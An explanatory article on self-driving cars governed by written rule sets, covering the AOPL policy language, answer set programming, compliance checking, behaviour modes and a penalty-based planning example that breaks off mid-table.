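# Self-driving cars governed by rule sets: specifying traffic rules and checking compliance

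## What does it mean for a self-driving car to be governed by a rule set?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and find its route. A rule set governs the car when people have written down which actions it may, must or must not take, and those rules affect how it drives. A neural network can instead learn from recorded driving, in which case the rules the car follows exist only as regularities in its behaviour. The robotaxis (driverless taxis) of 2026 combine the two approaches, in proportions that their makers only partly disclose.

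Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, described a car "programmed with a set of rules" whose goal is to carry a passenger to a destination through a busy city street. The car has two rules. It must always obey traffic laws and signals, such as speed limits, stop signs and traffic lights, and it must prioritise the safety of its passengers and of other drivers.

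These are different kinds of rule. The first refers to a body of law and contains hardly any driving instructions itself. Those are in a traffic code that legislators wrote for people, and someone has to find them, work out which ones apply in this city, and put them into a form that software can use. Once that is done, though, there is usually a definite answer to whether the car ran a red light.

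The second rule names a value. It mentions no action and no condition, so nobody can point to the moment at which the car broke it. It also leaves open what safety takes priority over. Speed, presumably, but perhaps also the first rule: Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of methods for building traffic law into driving software, give the example of a car that has to cross a lane line to avoid an obstacle. (Read literally, the second rule also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, which can hardly have been the intention.)

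Two years later, *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) replaced the pair with eleven numbered statements for a toy city. These include particular duties, such as stopping when pedestrians are crossing and staying put near a stopped school bus, in place of an instruction to prioritise safety.

### The basic terms

The toy city has fourteen numbered locations, a grid of streets, a few signs and lights, and one car. It is simple enough to illustrate each term.

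An *agent* is anything that picks actions to pursue a goal, in this case the driving software. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For example, the car is at location 6, people are crossing the street at location 4, and a certain light is red. Some facts, like the color of the light, can change during the trip, while others, like the speed limit on a stretch of road, stay fixed. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next. The toy car can either drive to a connected location at a chosen speed or stop where it is. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. To get from 6 to 1, for instance, the car can drive to 5, then 4, then 3, then 1.

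A *policy* is a set of rules about which actions the agent may, must or must not take in given conditions. Tummala's two sentences are one policy, and the eleven statements are another. An *authorization* is a policy rule that permits or forbids an action. For example, the toy car may proceed through an intersection when the light turns green, and it may not roll over a stop sign. An *obligation* is a policy rule that requires the agent to take an action or refrain from one. For example, the car must stop when pedestrians are crossing, and it must not enter a road with a "Do not enter" sign.

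*Compliance* describes how the car's actions relate to the policy. Under authorizations, an action is *strongly compliant* if the policy explicitly permits it, like driving on green, and *non-compliant* if the policy explicitly forbids it, like rolling over the stop sign. If the policy does neither, the action is *underspecified* ("weakly compliant" in Tummala's 2023 paper). In the toy city, driving at the speed limit down an empty street with no light or sign seems to be underspecified, since none of the eleven statements covers it. An obligation, such as stopping for pedestrians, is either met or not met.

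Compliance here means following the policy as written, which may differ greatly from following the law. The toy car could satisfy all eleven statements while driving at night without headlights, because none of them covers headlights. The same gap exists in more ambitious work. Manas and colleagues note that encoding an entire traffic code takes a lot of work, and that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways or basic intersections.

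### How a solver finds a plan

Tummala and Inclezan use answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. The programmer writes statements about what is true, what can happen and what must not happen, rather than the step-by-step instructions of an ordinary program. A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for collections of facts, called answer sets, that fit all the statements at once.

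The program for the toy city might state that the car starts at 6, and that one road leads from 6 to 5 and another from 6 to 8. A car that drives along a road is at the other end one step later. At each step the car takes one of the actions open to it, and after four steps it must be at 1. An answer set of this program is a complete history of a possible trip, and the actions in that history are a plan. In one answer set, the car goes through 5, 4 and 3; in another, it goes through 8, 7 and 2. If the road from 6 to 8 has a "Do not enter" sign, as it does in Tummala and Inclezan's city, one added line can exclude any history in which the car enters such a road. This removes the second route and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

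Statements can also contain an "unless". For example, the car may go on green unless some other rule forbids it. The solver treats going as permitted as long as nothing in the program blocks it. This suits traffic rules well because so many of them have exceptions.

Tummala and Inclezan write the rules in AOPL, a dedicated policy language, and attach penalties for breaking them. A plan that breaks a rule is penalized but remains available, which is less blunt than excluding every such plan.

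A moving car needs more than a single plan, because the situation changes while the car carries the plan out. In earlier work from the same group, *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) run the solver in a loop in which the agent interprets its observations, finds the action it intends, attempts it, observes the result and starts again. They assume that the agent can make correct observations, which is most of the engineering work for a car in traffic.

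### The parts of a driving system, and where rules can enter

In the toy city, "pedestrians are crossing at location 4" is a fact in the program. On a real street, the software has to decide many times a second whether it is true, using camera images, other sensor data and maps. Deciding whether such a condition holds now is called *grounding*, and a written rule can't work reliably unless its conditions are grounded reliably.

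The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) divides its driving software into five functions. Localization determines where the car is. Perception turns sensor data into objects such as cars, cyclists and traffic lights. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users from their past movement and from context such as road geometry (Manas and Paschke, 2025, *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*). Planning uses those forecasts to generate a safe, legal and comfortable path for the car. Control then turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Planning often has two levels, one that picks a manoeuvre ("change lane to the left") and one that computes the exact trajectory, which is the path and its timing.

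Explicit rules can enter at several points in this chain, most directly in the planner. If a rule can be written as an inequality, such as keeping at least a minimum distance from the car ahead, engineers can make it a constraint on the trajectory, so that the planner excludes any path that breaks it. They can also apply rules one level up, to the manoeuvres. Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that retrieves the traffic rules relevant to the scene from a database and removes the manoeuvres that would violate them, such as changing lanes to overtake in a no-passing zone.

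A neural network planner may not produce a list of options for the rules to edit. Rules can instead filter its output. The network outputs a trajectory, and a separate program accepts or rejects it. If the program rejects it, the car needs a fallback, such as another trajectory or a safe stop. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks rules while the car drives, may be able to reject trajectories, or it may only log violations and raise an alarm.

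Checking can also wait until the drive is over, when the whole drive is on record and the computer has as much time as it needs. Work in logic programming began with this kind of checking. Meyer and Inclezan point out that Gelfond and Lobo designed AOPL from the position of an outside observer who judges actions after they have occurred. Meyer and Inclezan's own contribution was to have an agent apply the same judgement to actions it has not yet taken. For cars, checking after the drive can keep a bad software version off the road, but it can't stop the car from hitting a pedestrian during that drive.

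Developers can also bring rules into a car indirectly, by rewarding a learning system for keeping traffic rules and penalizing it for breaking them, usually in simulation. Manas and Paschke count this among the main ways of bringing rules into learned planners, but note that the rewards are hard to design and the system needs a great deal of training data. In their comparison, formal logic offers strong safety guarantees and readable rules, but requires heavy computation that is difficult to run in real time. When a rule enters only through training, the car also holds no separate text of the rule for anyone to inspect.

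### What current robotaxis run

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system in which a generative machine-learning model produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. The learned parts exchange information mostly as embeddings, long lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret. But the system also keeps a compact description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, and Waymo says one reason is to allow validation during the drive. Checking a rule such as "stop for crossing pedestrians" requires the software to represent pedestrians, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may not do so in a readable form.

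Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a shift towards learning. The company says it has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. A validation layer still checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so even if the standard is a written law, the judgement of whether a trajectory meets it is at least partly learned. Waymo does not list the laws that the layer covers or explain how its engineers encoded them. After the drive, another learned system, the Critic, searches road and simulation data for undesirable behaviour, including breaches of traffic law.

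Zoox also has an independent check on the planned trajectory, which uses its own perception and can veto what the main system proposes (The Next Web, 2026). As Zoox describes it, however, this is a check for collisions, so it would presumably pass a trajectory that runs a red light at an empty junction. Following the rules of the road is a goal of the planner and one of the measures that Zoox tracks before it clears new software for release. The primary measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death. The company largely decides how much rule-breaking is acceptable at that stage, since the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, a gap that Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) stresses.

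Other developers want less explicit structure. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, argues that such a network can learn "subtle value judgments" from real driving. If he is right, training data could supply what Tummala's second rule names but does not specify. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because stricter standards favour the company with the longest record. Neither man's statement includes data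 on how often the cars break traffic rules.

No deployed car is known to run logic programs like Tummala and Inclezan's. These model a car driving alone on a grid, with no uncertainty about whether pedestrians are crossing. The programs offer a version of the problem in which a reader can inspect every rule and every consequence of a rule.

### What a rule set has to do

A rule set has to make clear what it requires, and Tummala's second rule is unclear until someone decides which actions count as putting safety first. Compliance also has to be checkable, on board or afterwards, from facts that sensors and maps can supply. Finally, the rules have to allow the car to reach its destination. This is easy to overlook because Tummala made the destination part of the car's goal rather than its rules, and a parked car can obey every speed limit and red light without moving. Meyer and Inclezan had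 a related worry about agents that blindly obey every prohibition, "even if this may be detrimental". Each prohibition added to make a policy more definite can also rule out some plans for reaching the destination, and in heavy city traffic there may be none left.

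## How can a driving policy be written so that a program can check it?

Before a program can check a driving rule, someone has to split the rule into parts. "Stop when pedestrians are crossing" contains an action (stopping), a condition (people are crossing) and a verdict (the car must take the action). Most traffic rules have the same three parts. They also have exceptions, many of them unwritten, so the notation needs a way for one rule to override another.

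### The policy language AOPL

A driving policy can be written so that a program can check it using the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008. The user first describes which objects exist in the domain, which facts can change, which actions the agent can take and what those actions do. Policy rules can use only the terms in this description, so a rule can mention headlights only if the description includes them.

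An AOPL rule assigns a verdict to an action when a condition holds. Verdicts use two predicates, *permitted* and *obl* ("obligatory"), and ¬ means "not". *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) gives the traditional names for the resulting forms, which are shown here with driving examples.

| Form | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| permitted(e) if cond | permission | The car may drive on if the light is green. |
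| ¬permitted(e) if cond | prohibition | The car may not drive on at a stop sign if it is still rolling. |
| obl(e) if cond | obligation | The car must stop if pedestrians are crossing. |
| obl(¬e) if cond | obligation to refrain | The car must not enter a road if it has a "Do not enter" sign. |
| ¬obl(e) if cond | dispensation | The car need not stop if a police officer waves it through. |

Each form comes in a strict and a defeasible version. A strict rule applies whenever its condition holds. A defeasible rule contains the word *normally*, and any strict rule with the opposite verdict overrides it. If two defeasible rules conflict, the policy's author can write prefer(d1, d2) to make the rule labelled d1 override the one labelled d2. Strict rules cannot appear in a prefer statement, so a conflict between two of them stays unresolved.

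The word "strict" describes when a rule applies, not whether the car can break it. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, warn that a strict prohibition does not exclude the plans that violate it. In their programs, and in Tummala and Inclezan's, an agent can break both strict and defeasible rules, but it incurs penalty points for doing so.

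### The eleven statements of the Traffic Norms Domain

Tummala and Inclezan call their toy city the Traffic Norms Domain. In the formal rules, drive(A, B, S) means driving from location A to a connected location B at speed S, and stop(A) means stopping at A.

| No. | Statement | Form | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No driving more than 5 mph over a limit below 55 mph | prohibition | defeasible |
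| 2 | No driving more than 10 mph over a limit of 55 mph or higher | prohibition | defeasible |
| 3 | Do not enter roads marked "Do not enter" | obligation to refrain | strict |
| 4 | No rolling over a stop sign | prohibition | strict |
| 5 | Do not move when a school bus is stopped | obligation to refrain | strict |
| 6 | Stop when pedestrians are crossing | obligation | strict |
| 7 | The car may go through an intersection when the light turns green | permission | defeasible |
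| 8 | The car may drive when the light is yellow | permission | defeasible |
| 9 | Do not cross an intersection on red | obligation to refrain | strict |
| 10 | Rule 1 overrides rules 7 and 8 | priority | – |
| 11 | Rule 2 overrides rules 7 and 8 | priority | – |

The paper classes the two speeding rules as cultural norms, which explains why they allow a margin over the posted limit. A car doing 29 mph in a 25 mph zone still complies with the policy.

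The "Form" column lists a "Do not enter" sign as an obligation to refrain and a ban on rolling over a stop sign as a prohibition, although a driver would see both as bans. Tummala and Inclezan give no reason for the difference, but it affects how the program classifies the car's actions.

### Two rules, from sentence to program

The pedestrian rule (number 6) is the simpler of the two to encode. In AOPL it becomes one line:

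```
r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
```

The label r6(L) contains a variable, so the line stands for fourteen rules, one for each location. A Python program by Tummala and Inclezan then translates AOPL into statements for the solver. For location 4, the translation consists of four facts.

| ASP fact | Content |
|---|---|
| `rule(r6(4))` | A rule named r6(4) exists. |
| `type(r6(4), strict)` | The rule is strict. |
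| `head(r6(4), obl(stop(4)))` | Its verdict is that the car must stop at 4. |
| `mbr(b(r6(4)), pedestrians_are_crossing(4))` | Its condition (b, for "body") has one member: pedestrians are crossing at 4. |

This translation is longer than Gelfond and Lobo's own, which turned the line directly into a program rule that makes stop(4) obligatory whenever pedestrians are crossing at 4. Their version reaches the same conclusion, but its answer set doesn't record which rule produced it. Inclezan introduced the longer version, called a reified translation, in which every rule is an object with a name, type, verdict and condition. Other parts of the program can then reason about the rules themselves, for instance to list the ones the car broke. Tummala and Inclezan added time steps so that a program can follow a whole trip.

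The speeding rule (number 1) involves four quantities: the two ends of the road, the car's speed and the speed limit. With readable variable names, it looks like this:

```
r1(A, B, Speed, Limit):
    normally ¬permitted(drive(A, B, Speed))
    if speed_limit(A, B, Limit), Speed > Limit + 5, Limit < 55
```

The word "normally" makes the rule defeasible, so the translator records its type as defeasible. In one scenario, the road from location 6 to location 5 has a limit of 25 mph. For a car driving on it at 45 mph, the condition has three members: the limit on this road is 25, 45 is greater than 30, and 25 is less than 55. Solvers don't accept a comparison sign inside a stored fact, so the translator writes gt(45, 30) and lt(25, 55), and a few extra rules define gt and lt. Statement 10, which ranks the speeding rule above the green-light permission, becomes a prefer fact.

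Only the translation from AOPL to the solver's language is automatic. A person still writes the AOPL and does most of the interpretation at that stage. The pedestrian rule shows how easy it is to leave out a condition. Tummala and Inclezan explain that the rule should apply only when people are crossing at the car's own location, but the formula doesn't mention where the car is. Read literally, it obliges a car at location 6 to stop at location 4. The car can't do this, so it would break the rule at every step until the pedestrians were gone. A later version of their program applies a rule only if the car is physically able to take the action the rule concerns. They present this as a way to make the solver faster, but it also seems to fix the problem with the pedestrian rule.

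### Deciding whether a rule applies

At each time step, the program works out which rules are in force and checks the car's action only against those. For a strict rule it needs to know only that the condition holds. For a defeasible rule there are two further tests (":-" means "if"):

```
holds(Rule, Step) :- type(Rule, defeasible), holds(b(Rule), Step),
    opp(Rule, Opposite), not holds(Opposite, Step),
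    not holds(ab(Rule), Step).
```

A defeasible rule applies at a step if its condition holds, the program does not derive the opposite verdict, and the rule is not abnormal (ab). A rule is abnormal if the author prefers another rule to it and that rule's condition holds.

Suppose the car is at location 6 with a green light, and the program checks whether it may drive to location 5 at 45 mph. The conditions of the speeding rule and the green-light permission both hold. Because the policy's author prefers the speeding rule, the program treats the permission as abnormal and does not apply it. Nothing else opposes the speeding rule, so the program concludes that the car may not make the drive at 45 mph. At 25 mph, the speeding rule's condition does not hold, so the permission applies and the car may go.

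The two reified translations differ on missing information. In Inclezan's version, a condition holds only if the program can count every member of it as true. Tummala and Inclezan's version treats a condition as satisfied unless some member of it is known to be false. The choice makes no difference in the toy city, where the program always has a complete description of the state. On a real street it would. If the camera couldn't make out the pedestrians, the second version would have the car stop, which is cautious. But if the camera couldn't make out the colour of the light, the second version would also let the green-light permission apply. (The red-light rule would apply as well, so the car would be permitted to go and obliged not to.)

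### Judging the car's actions

An *elementary* action is a single thing that the car does, and a *compound* action is a set of elementary actions that it takes at the same moment. The program for a given state may have one answer set or several. Tummala and Inclezan define the three standings under authorizations in terms of these answer sets:

- An action is strongly compliant if, for every elementary action e in it, every answer set contains permitted(e).
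- It is non-compliant if, for every elementary action e in it, every answer set contains ¬permitted(e).
- It is underspecified if, for every elementary action e in it, no answer set contains either.

The car passes the test for obligations if it takes every action that the policy obliges it to take and none that the policy obliges it not to take. An action is strongly compliant with the whole policy only if it is strongly compliant under the authorizations and also passes the test for obligations.

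On the road with the 25 mph limit, driving at 25 on a green light is strongly compliant because of the green-light permission. Driving at 45 on the same light is non-compliant. If the road has no light and no sign, driving at 25 is underspecified because neither the speeding rule nor the light permissions apply.

Other cases get less intuitive results. Driving at 30 on the green light is strongly compliant, although it is over the posted limit, because the permission covers every speed that the speeding rule does not forbid. The authorizations leave running a red light at 25 underspecified. The red-light rule is an obligation to refrain, so no authorization forbids the action, and only the test for obligations detects the violation. A program that checked only authorizations would put a car running a red light in the same category as a car on an empty street.

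Gelfond and Lobo originally defined the middle category more broadly, as weakly compliant actions, which are those the policy does not forbid. Inclezan proved that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant. Because one category contains the other, a planner can't use the two to prefer explicitly permitted actions to those the policy doesn't mention, so Inclezan put the unmentioned actions in a separate category, called underspecified.

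A compound action can fall outside all three categories, because each definition requires *every* elementary action in it to have the same standing. If the car drives through a green light and sounds its horn, the driving is strongly compliant, but the horn is underspecified because no rule mentions horns. If a twelfth rule forbade the horn, the compound action would still not count as non-compliant, even though part of it was forbidden. Under Meyer and Inclezan's earlier definition, from 2021, one forbidden action makes the whole compound action non-compliant, which is surely closer to what a traffic court would hold. The gap matters little in the Traffic Norms Domain, because the car takes one action at a time in the sample plans and the program assigns penalties to elementary actions anyway.

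### Finding flaws before the car drives

Because the rules are objects in a program, the solver can also check the policy itself for problems. Inclezan proposed a set of small programs for this. Each rule includes the English sentence it came from, so when two rules conflict, the policy author gets back both sentences and the facts that triggered the rules.

*Inconsistency* arises when one strict rule permits an action and another strict rule forbids it in the same state. The actual policy avoids this only because its author wrote "normally" in the right places. If the green-light permission were strict, a car at an intersection with both a green light and a stop sign would be both strictly permitted and strictly forbidden to drive through without stopping. In Gelfond and Lobo's translation, the program for that state has no answer set, so the policy's author can see that something is wrong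 but not what. Inclezan's version identifies the two conflicting rules.

Gelfond and Lobo had encountered the same flaw in a military example, in which officers may not command missions they authorised, but colonels may. They dealt with it by assuming that both rules must be defeasible. Inclezan objects that this won't scale to large policies and that it leaves the decision to whoever encodes the policy, who may know less about the domain than the policy's author. The objection seems even stronger for traffic law, where an engineer usually writes the logic but the exceptions are a matter for lawyers.

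*Ambiguity* arises when two defeasible rules conflict and the policy's author has stated no preference between them. Deleting statement 10 would make the policy ambiguous. For a car driving at 45 mph in the 25 mph zone on a green light, the speeding rule would apply unless the program derived the permission, and the green-light permission would apply unless it derived the prohibition. Both outcomes are coherent, so the program would have two answer sets, one permitting driving at 45 and the other forbidding it. The action would therefore fit none of the three compliance categories. Tummala and Inclezan leave ambiguous policies to future work, noting that ambiguity usually reflects a mistake in a policy's design.

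*Underspecification* can be deliberate, and Inclezan's programs distinguish two causes. The policy may have no authorization statement about the action, as with stopping in the Traffic Norms Domain, or it may have some whose conditions fail, as with driving at the limit down a street without a light. In the second case, the program lists the conditions that failed. An accidental gap can distort planning, because an agent that looks for the most compliant plan may never choose an action that the policy's author forgot to permit. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes a "safe" setting in which the agent first achieves as many of its subgoals as it can, then maximises the share of explicitly permitted actions, and only then considers the length of the plan. With the eleven traffic statements, that setting would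 favour a detour past green lights over a short, quiet street that has none.

A policy can also contain *conflicting obligations*. Suppose the city adds an obligation not to stop on a railway crossing, and people then walk across the road there. The pedestrian rule obliges the car to stop and the new rule obliges it not to, so the car breaks one of them whatever it does.

If the policy writer instead states the railway rule as a prohibition, with ¬permitted in place of obl(¬), the solver finds another flaw, called a *modality conflict*, in which the policy both forbids and requires an action. AOPL allows such conflicts because Gelfond and Lobo defined compliance separately for authorizations and obligations. Tummala had warned that the two could conflict and that policy writers therefore need to specify both precisely.

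Inclezan ranks these conflicts by urgency. The most urgent is a policy that requires a forbidden action. The next is a policy that permits an action and also obliges the agent not to take it. The Traffic Norms policy does this whenever a school bus is stopped and the light is green, letting the car drive while also obliging it not to. The least urgent is a duty to do something that no authorization covers, such as the pedestrian rule, which requires stopping although nothing in the policy permits it. Inclezan's checker would therefore report at least two problems in the eleven statements, but the car can still follow every rule by waiting for the bus and stopping for the pedestrians.

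The checker compares only rules about the same action, so it misses some conflicts. When pedestrians are crossing and the light is green, one rule requires the car to stop and another permits it to drive. The car can't do both at once, but the checker reports no conflict because stop and drive are different actions.

Meyer and Inclezan had handled such conflicts automatically. They changed the translation so that a defeasible permission lapses when there is an obligation to refrain from the same action, which would cancel the green light's permission next to a stopped bus. They also added constraints that make a policy inconsistent if it still both forbids and requires an action. The 2023 framework instead reports the problem and leaves the repair to the policy's author. This is more useful while the rules are still being drafted, but automatic repair is more useful for a car on the road.

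These checks have limits that Inclezan mostly acknowledges. Each check examines one action in one state and requires complete information about that state. A thorough review would cover every possible state, but in the toy city, pedestrians alone can be present or absent at each of fourteen locations, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 combinations. A clash usually depends on only a few facts, so nobody would need to try every combination, but someone still has to decide which facts to vary. Rule conditions also cannot mention permissions or obligations. Finally, the checks concern how the rules fit together, so a policy with a tolerance of 50 mph instead of 5 would pass all of them.

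### Why not plain soft constraints?

Answer set programming can already express rules that an agent may break for a penalty. A *soft constraint* describes something undesirable and assigns it a numerical penalty, and the solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total. A programmer could write the speeding rule without AOPL, as a one-line soft constraint that penalizes any drive action more than 5 mph over the limit.

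Glaze and Inclezan reply that flaws would then be hard to find. Tummala and Inclezan give two more reasons: AOPL has a built-in way to rank rules and determine which apply at a given moment, and the agent can report which rules it broke and the penalty for each violation.

Being able to report which rule was broken is a weaker reason to use AOPL than it seems. Tummala and Inclezan's program ranks plans with soft constraints that carry the label of the broken rule, and anyone writing the policy directly in ASP could attach labels in the same way. AOPL compiles to ASP, so it can't express anything that ASP can't. It helps by imposing a discipline that careless programmers would not keep up on their own, although careful ones could.

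The ranking of rules also adds little to this particular policy. If the two permissions and the two priority statements (7, 8, 10 and 11) were deleted, every plan would incur the same penalties, because permissions carry no penalty and the priorities only stop the permissions from cancelling the speeding rules. Each of the remaining seven statements could be written as a soft constraint or a small group of them. Merhout and Inclezan accept that simple rules can be written directly in ASP and recommend AOPL for complicated sets. Eleven statements may not be complicated enough to show AOPL's benefit. No measurement settles the question, because Tummala and Inclezan compare their program with an earlier framework that also uses AOPL.

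The better argument for AOPL is that a policy written in it can be searched for flaws. If the eleven statements omit the ranking of the speeding rule above the green-light permission, AOPL can expose the omission. A set of soft constraints can't be ambiguous, because the solver adds up the penalties. The permission would never have been in the program, and nobody would have had to think about how the two rules relate.

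### Why not deontic logic?

Deontic logic, which goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright, is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It treats "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that" as operators on sentences, and its axioms define how these operators relate. One standard relation is that an action is forbidden exactly when there is an obligation not to take it.

Merhout and Inclezan give two reasons for not using classical deontic logic. It is largely static, whereas a driving policy concerns actions that change the situation. It also isn't directly executable, so a programmer can't just hand it to a solver. They concede that the second reason does not apply to newer work such as Pedro Cabalar's deontic extension of ASP, which has obligations and permissions as basic operators with a precise meaning and too compiles into ordinary ASP. The remaining argument for AOPL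 is that it is higher-level and works within a description of actions and their effects.

*A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, presents an alternative to AOPL, which Lobo also co-designed, for writing authorizations and obligations. Inclezan credits the group with already checking policies for modality conflicts and gaps in coverage, but considers AOPL's defeasible rules and preferences a clear advantage. Inclezan also notes that nobody had compared the two languages.

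AOPL differs most from deontic logic in that it does not treat "not permitted" and "obliged not to" as equivalent. Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo wanted to leave room for different interpretations. In the Traffic Norms Domain, this freedom mostly causes problems. Because of it, running a red light counts as underspecified, and a car next to a stopped school bus can have permission to drive.

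A policy author can restore the equivalence by adding two rules from Tummala and Inclezan. An action is not permitted if there is an obligation to refrain from it, and there is an obligation to refrain from an action if it is not permitted. Running a red light then becomes non-compliant, and the strict prohibition triggered by the stopped bus overrides the defeasible permission given by the green light. But the conditions of the new rules include obligations and permissions, which Inclezan's checks for flaws do not allow, so the policy author would have to extend the checks before relying on them again.

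## How does the car choose when no plan keeps every rule?

A planner that treats every rule as a hard limit returns no plan when every option breaks a rule, and the car stays where it is. Two of the three *behaviour modes* that Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan proposed in 2023 work this way. A human controller chooses the behaviour mode, which sets how the agent ranks compliance against other aims such as speed. Tummala and Inclezan, who built on the proposal, describe the modes roughly as follows.

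| Mode | May the agent break rules? | What it optimises, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | The highest share of explicitly permitted actions, then the fewest actions |
| Normal | No | The fewest actions, then the highest share of explicitly permitted actions |
| Risky | Yes | The fewest actions |

In the Traffic Norms Domain, the toy city with eleven rules, the car will usually have a compliant plan. It can obey speed limits by slowing down, and red lights, stop signs, pedestrians and school buses only require it to wait. Only a "Do not enter" sign closes a road permanently. A more common problem is that the compliant plan takes too long, for example when the car is part of a rescue. The Risky mode is meant for such emergencies.

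### The trouble with counting actions

A Risky agent ignores rules when it ranks plans, though it doesn't seek to break them. Tummala and Inclezan illustrate the problem with a trip from location 6 to location 1. In one plan, the car drives through 5, 4 and 3, doesn't stop for people crossing at 4, and may run a red light at the end. In another, it enters a "Do not enter" road at 8, continues through 7 and 2, and drives the last stretch at 65 mph where the limit is 45. A third plan takes the same route as the second but keeps to 45 mph on the last stretch. All three plans have four actions, so the Risky agent ranks them equally.

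Counting actions also distorts the careful modes, because an action counts once however long it takes. A 2024 follow-up, Inclezan, Harders and Tummala's *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describes agents that kept every rule but drove at 5 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, because they had no reason to go faster. The researchers acknowledge that such driving would cause traffic jams and suggest adding real travel time to the measures an agent optimises.

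The same paper replaced the three modes with five: paranoid, cautious, pragmatic, lazy and non-conforming. A paranoid agent accepts only plans in which the policy explicitly permits every action. It found no plan in any of the eleven traffic scenarios, because a traffic policy mostly lists what drivers may not do. A cautious agent resembles the Safe one. In a test set inside a building, it took ten actions to reach a room that other agents reached in four, because it made a detour to unlock a door, an action the policy explicitly permitted. Inclezan and colleagues compare this to seeking a reward for good behaviour.

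Glaze and Inclezan kept three modes but let the controller switch between them during a trip. After a switch, the agent makes a new plan from that step, and the program checks earlier actions against the mode in force when the agent took them. In their example, a mining robot has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order while avoiding dangerous ground. It needs 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal mode and 7 in Risky mode, in which it ignores both the order and the danger. A robot that starts in Safe mode and switches first to Normal and then to Risky needs 10 actions. Their agent also achieves as many subgoals as its mode allows, which suits a robot collecting three ores better than a car with one destination.

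None of these modes distinguishes a small violation from a serious one. The lazy agent comes closest, since it minimises the share of forbidden actions in its plan, but in a 25 mph zone, driving at 31 mph and driving at 85 mph each count as one forbidden action.

### Putting a price on each rule

Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with one new kind of statement and call the result AOPL-P. The statement penalty(r, p) attaches p penalty points to rule r, optionally under a condition. These are the penalties for the pedestrian rule (r6) and the speeding rule for limits below 55 mph (r1), with readable variable names:

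```
penalty(r6(L), 3)
penalty(r1(A, B, Speed, Limit), 1) if Speed - Limit < 10
penalty(r1(A, B, Speed, Limit), 2) if Speed - Limit >= 10, Speed - Limit < 20
penalty(r1(A, B, Speed, Limit), 3) if Speed - Limit >= 20
```

The speeding rule allows 5 mph over the limit, so the one-point band covers speeds 6 to 9 mph over. Rolling through a stop sign carries 2 points. Entering a "Do not enter" road, running a red light, moving near a stopped school bus and failing to stop for pedestrians carry 3 points each.

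The condition in a penalty statement may refer only to facts that stay fixed, such as a speed limit, so the penalty for speeding can't increase when people are near the road. To penalize speeding more in that case, the policy's author would have to write a separate rule with its own penalty.

Once the program has worked out which rules apply at a time step, it adds a penalty in any of three cases:

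- The car takes an action that an applicable rule does not permit, such as speeding.
- The car fails to take an action that an applicable rule requires, such as stopping for pedestrians.
- The car takes an action that an applicable rule obliges it to refrain from, such as entering a "Do not enter" road.

The program adds up these penalties over the whole plan. An ASP solver sums over a set, in which identical entries count only once, so each entry includes the rule's label and the time step as well as the points. Without the label and time step, five separate 3-point violations would add up to 3 instead of 15. The rule's label also lets the program penalize two violations in one action, where the older framework recorded a single non-compliant action.

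These points distinguish the second and third plans for the trip to location 1. Both plans incur 3 points for passing the "Do not enter" sign. The second incurs 3 more because it drives at 65 mph on the last road, which is 20 mph over the limit.

Tummala and Inclezan also measure time instead of counting actions. Driving from one location to the next takes 5 units at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, and 15 units at 35 mph or less. Stopping takes 2 units. The length of the road does not affect the score.

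The controller then sets one of two modes by adding a single fact to the program, *emergency* or *non_emergency*. Two soft constraints do the rest (":~" marks a soft constraint, and the number after "@" is its priority):

```
:~ add_penalty(Rule, Points, Step), penalty_priority(Y). [Points@Y, Rule, Step]
:~ add_time(Units, Step), time_priority(Y). [Units@Y, Step]
```

In an emergency, time has priority 2 and penalties have priority 1, so the solver finds the fastest plans and uses penalties only to choose among them. Outside an emergency, the priorities are reversed, so the solver minimises penalties and then picks the fastest of the plans left. Unlike the Safe and Normal modes, the non-emergency mode still returns a plan when every plan breaks some rule.

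### A trip from location 6 to location 10

In Tummala and Inclezan's main example, the car has to get from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and at step 3 a school bus is standing between locations 14 and 13. In emergency mode, the program produces this plan:

| Step | Action | Speed limit | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 10 | 3 for the sign, 3 for speeding |
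| 1 | Drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 mph | 5 | 3 for speeding |
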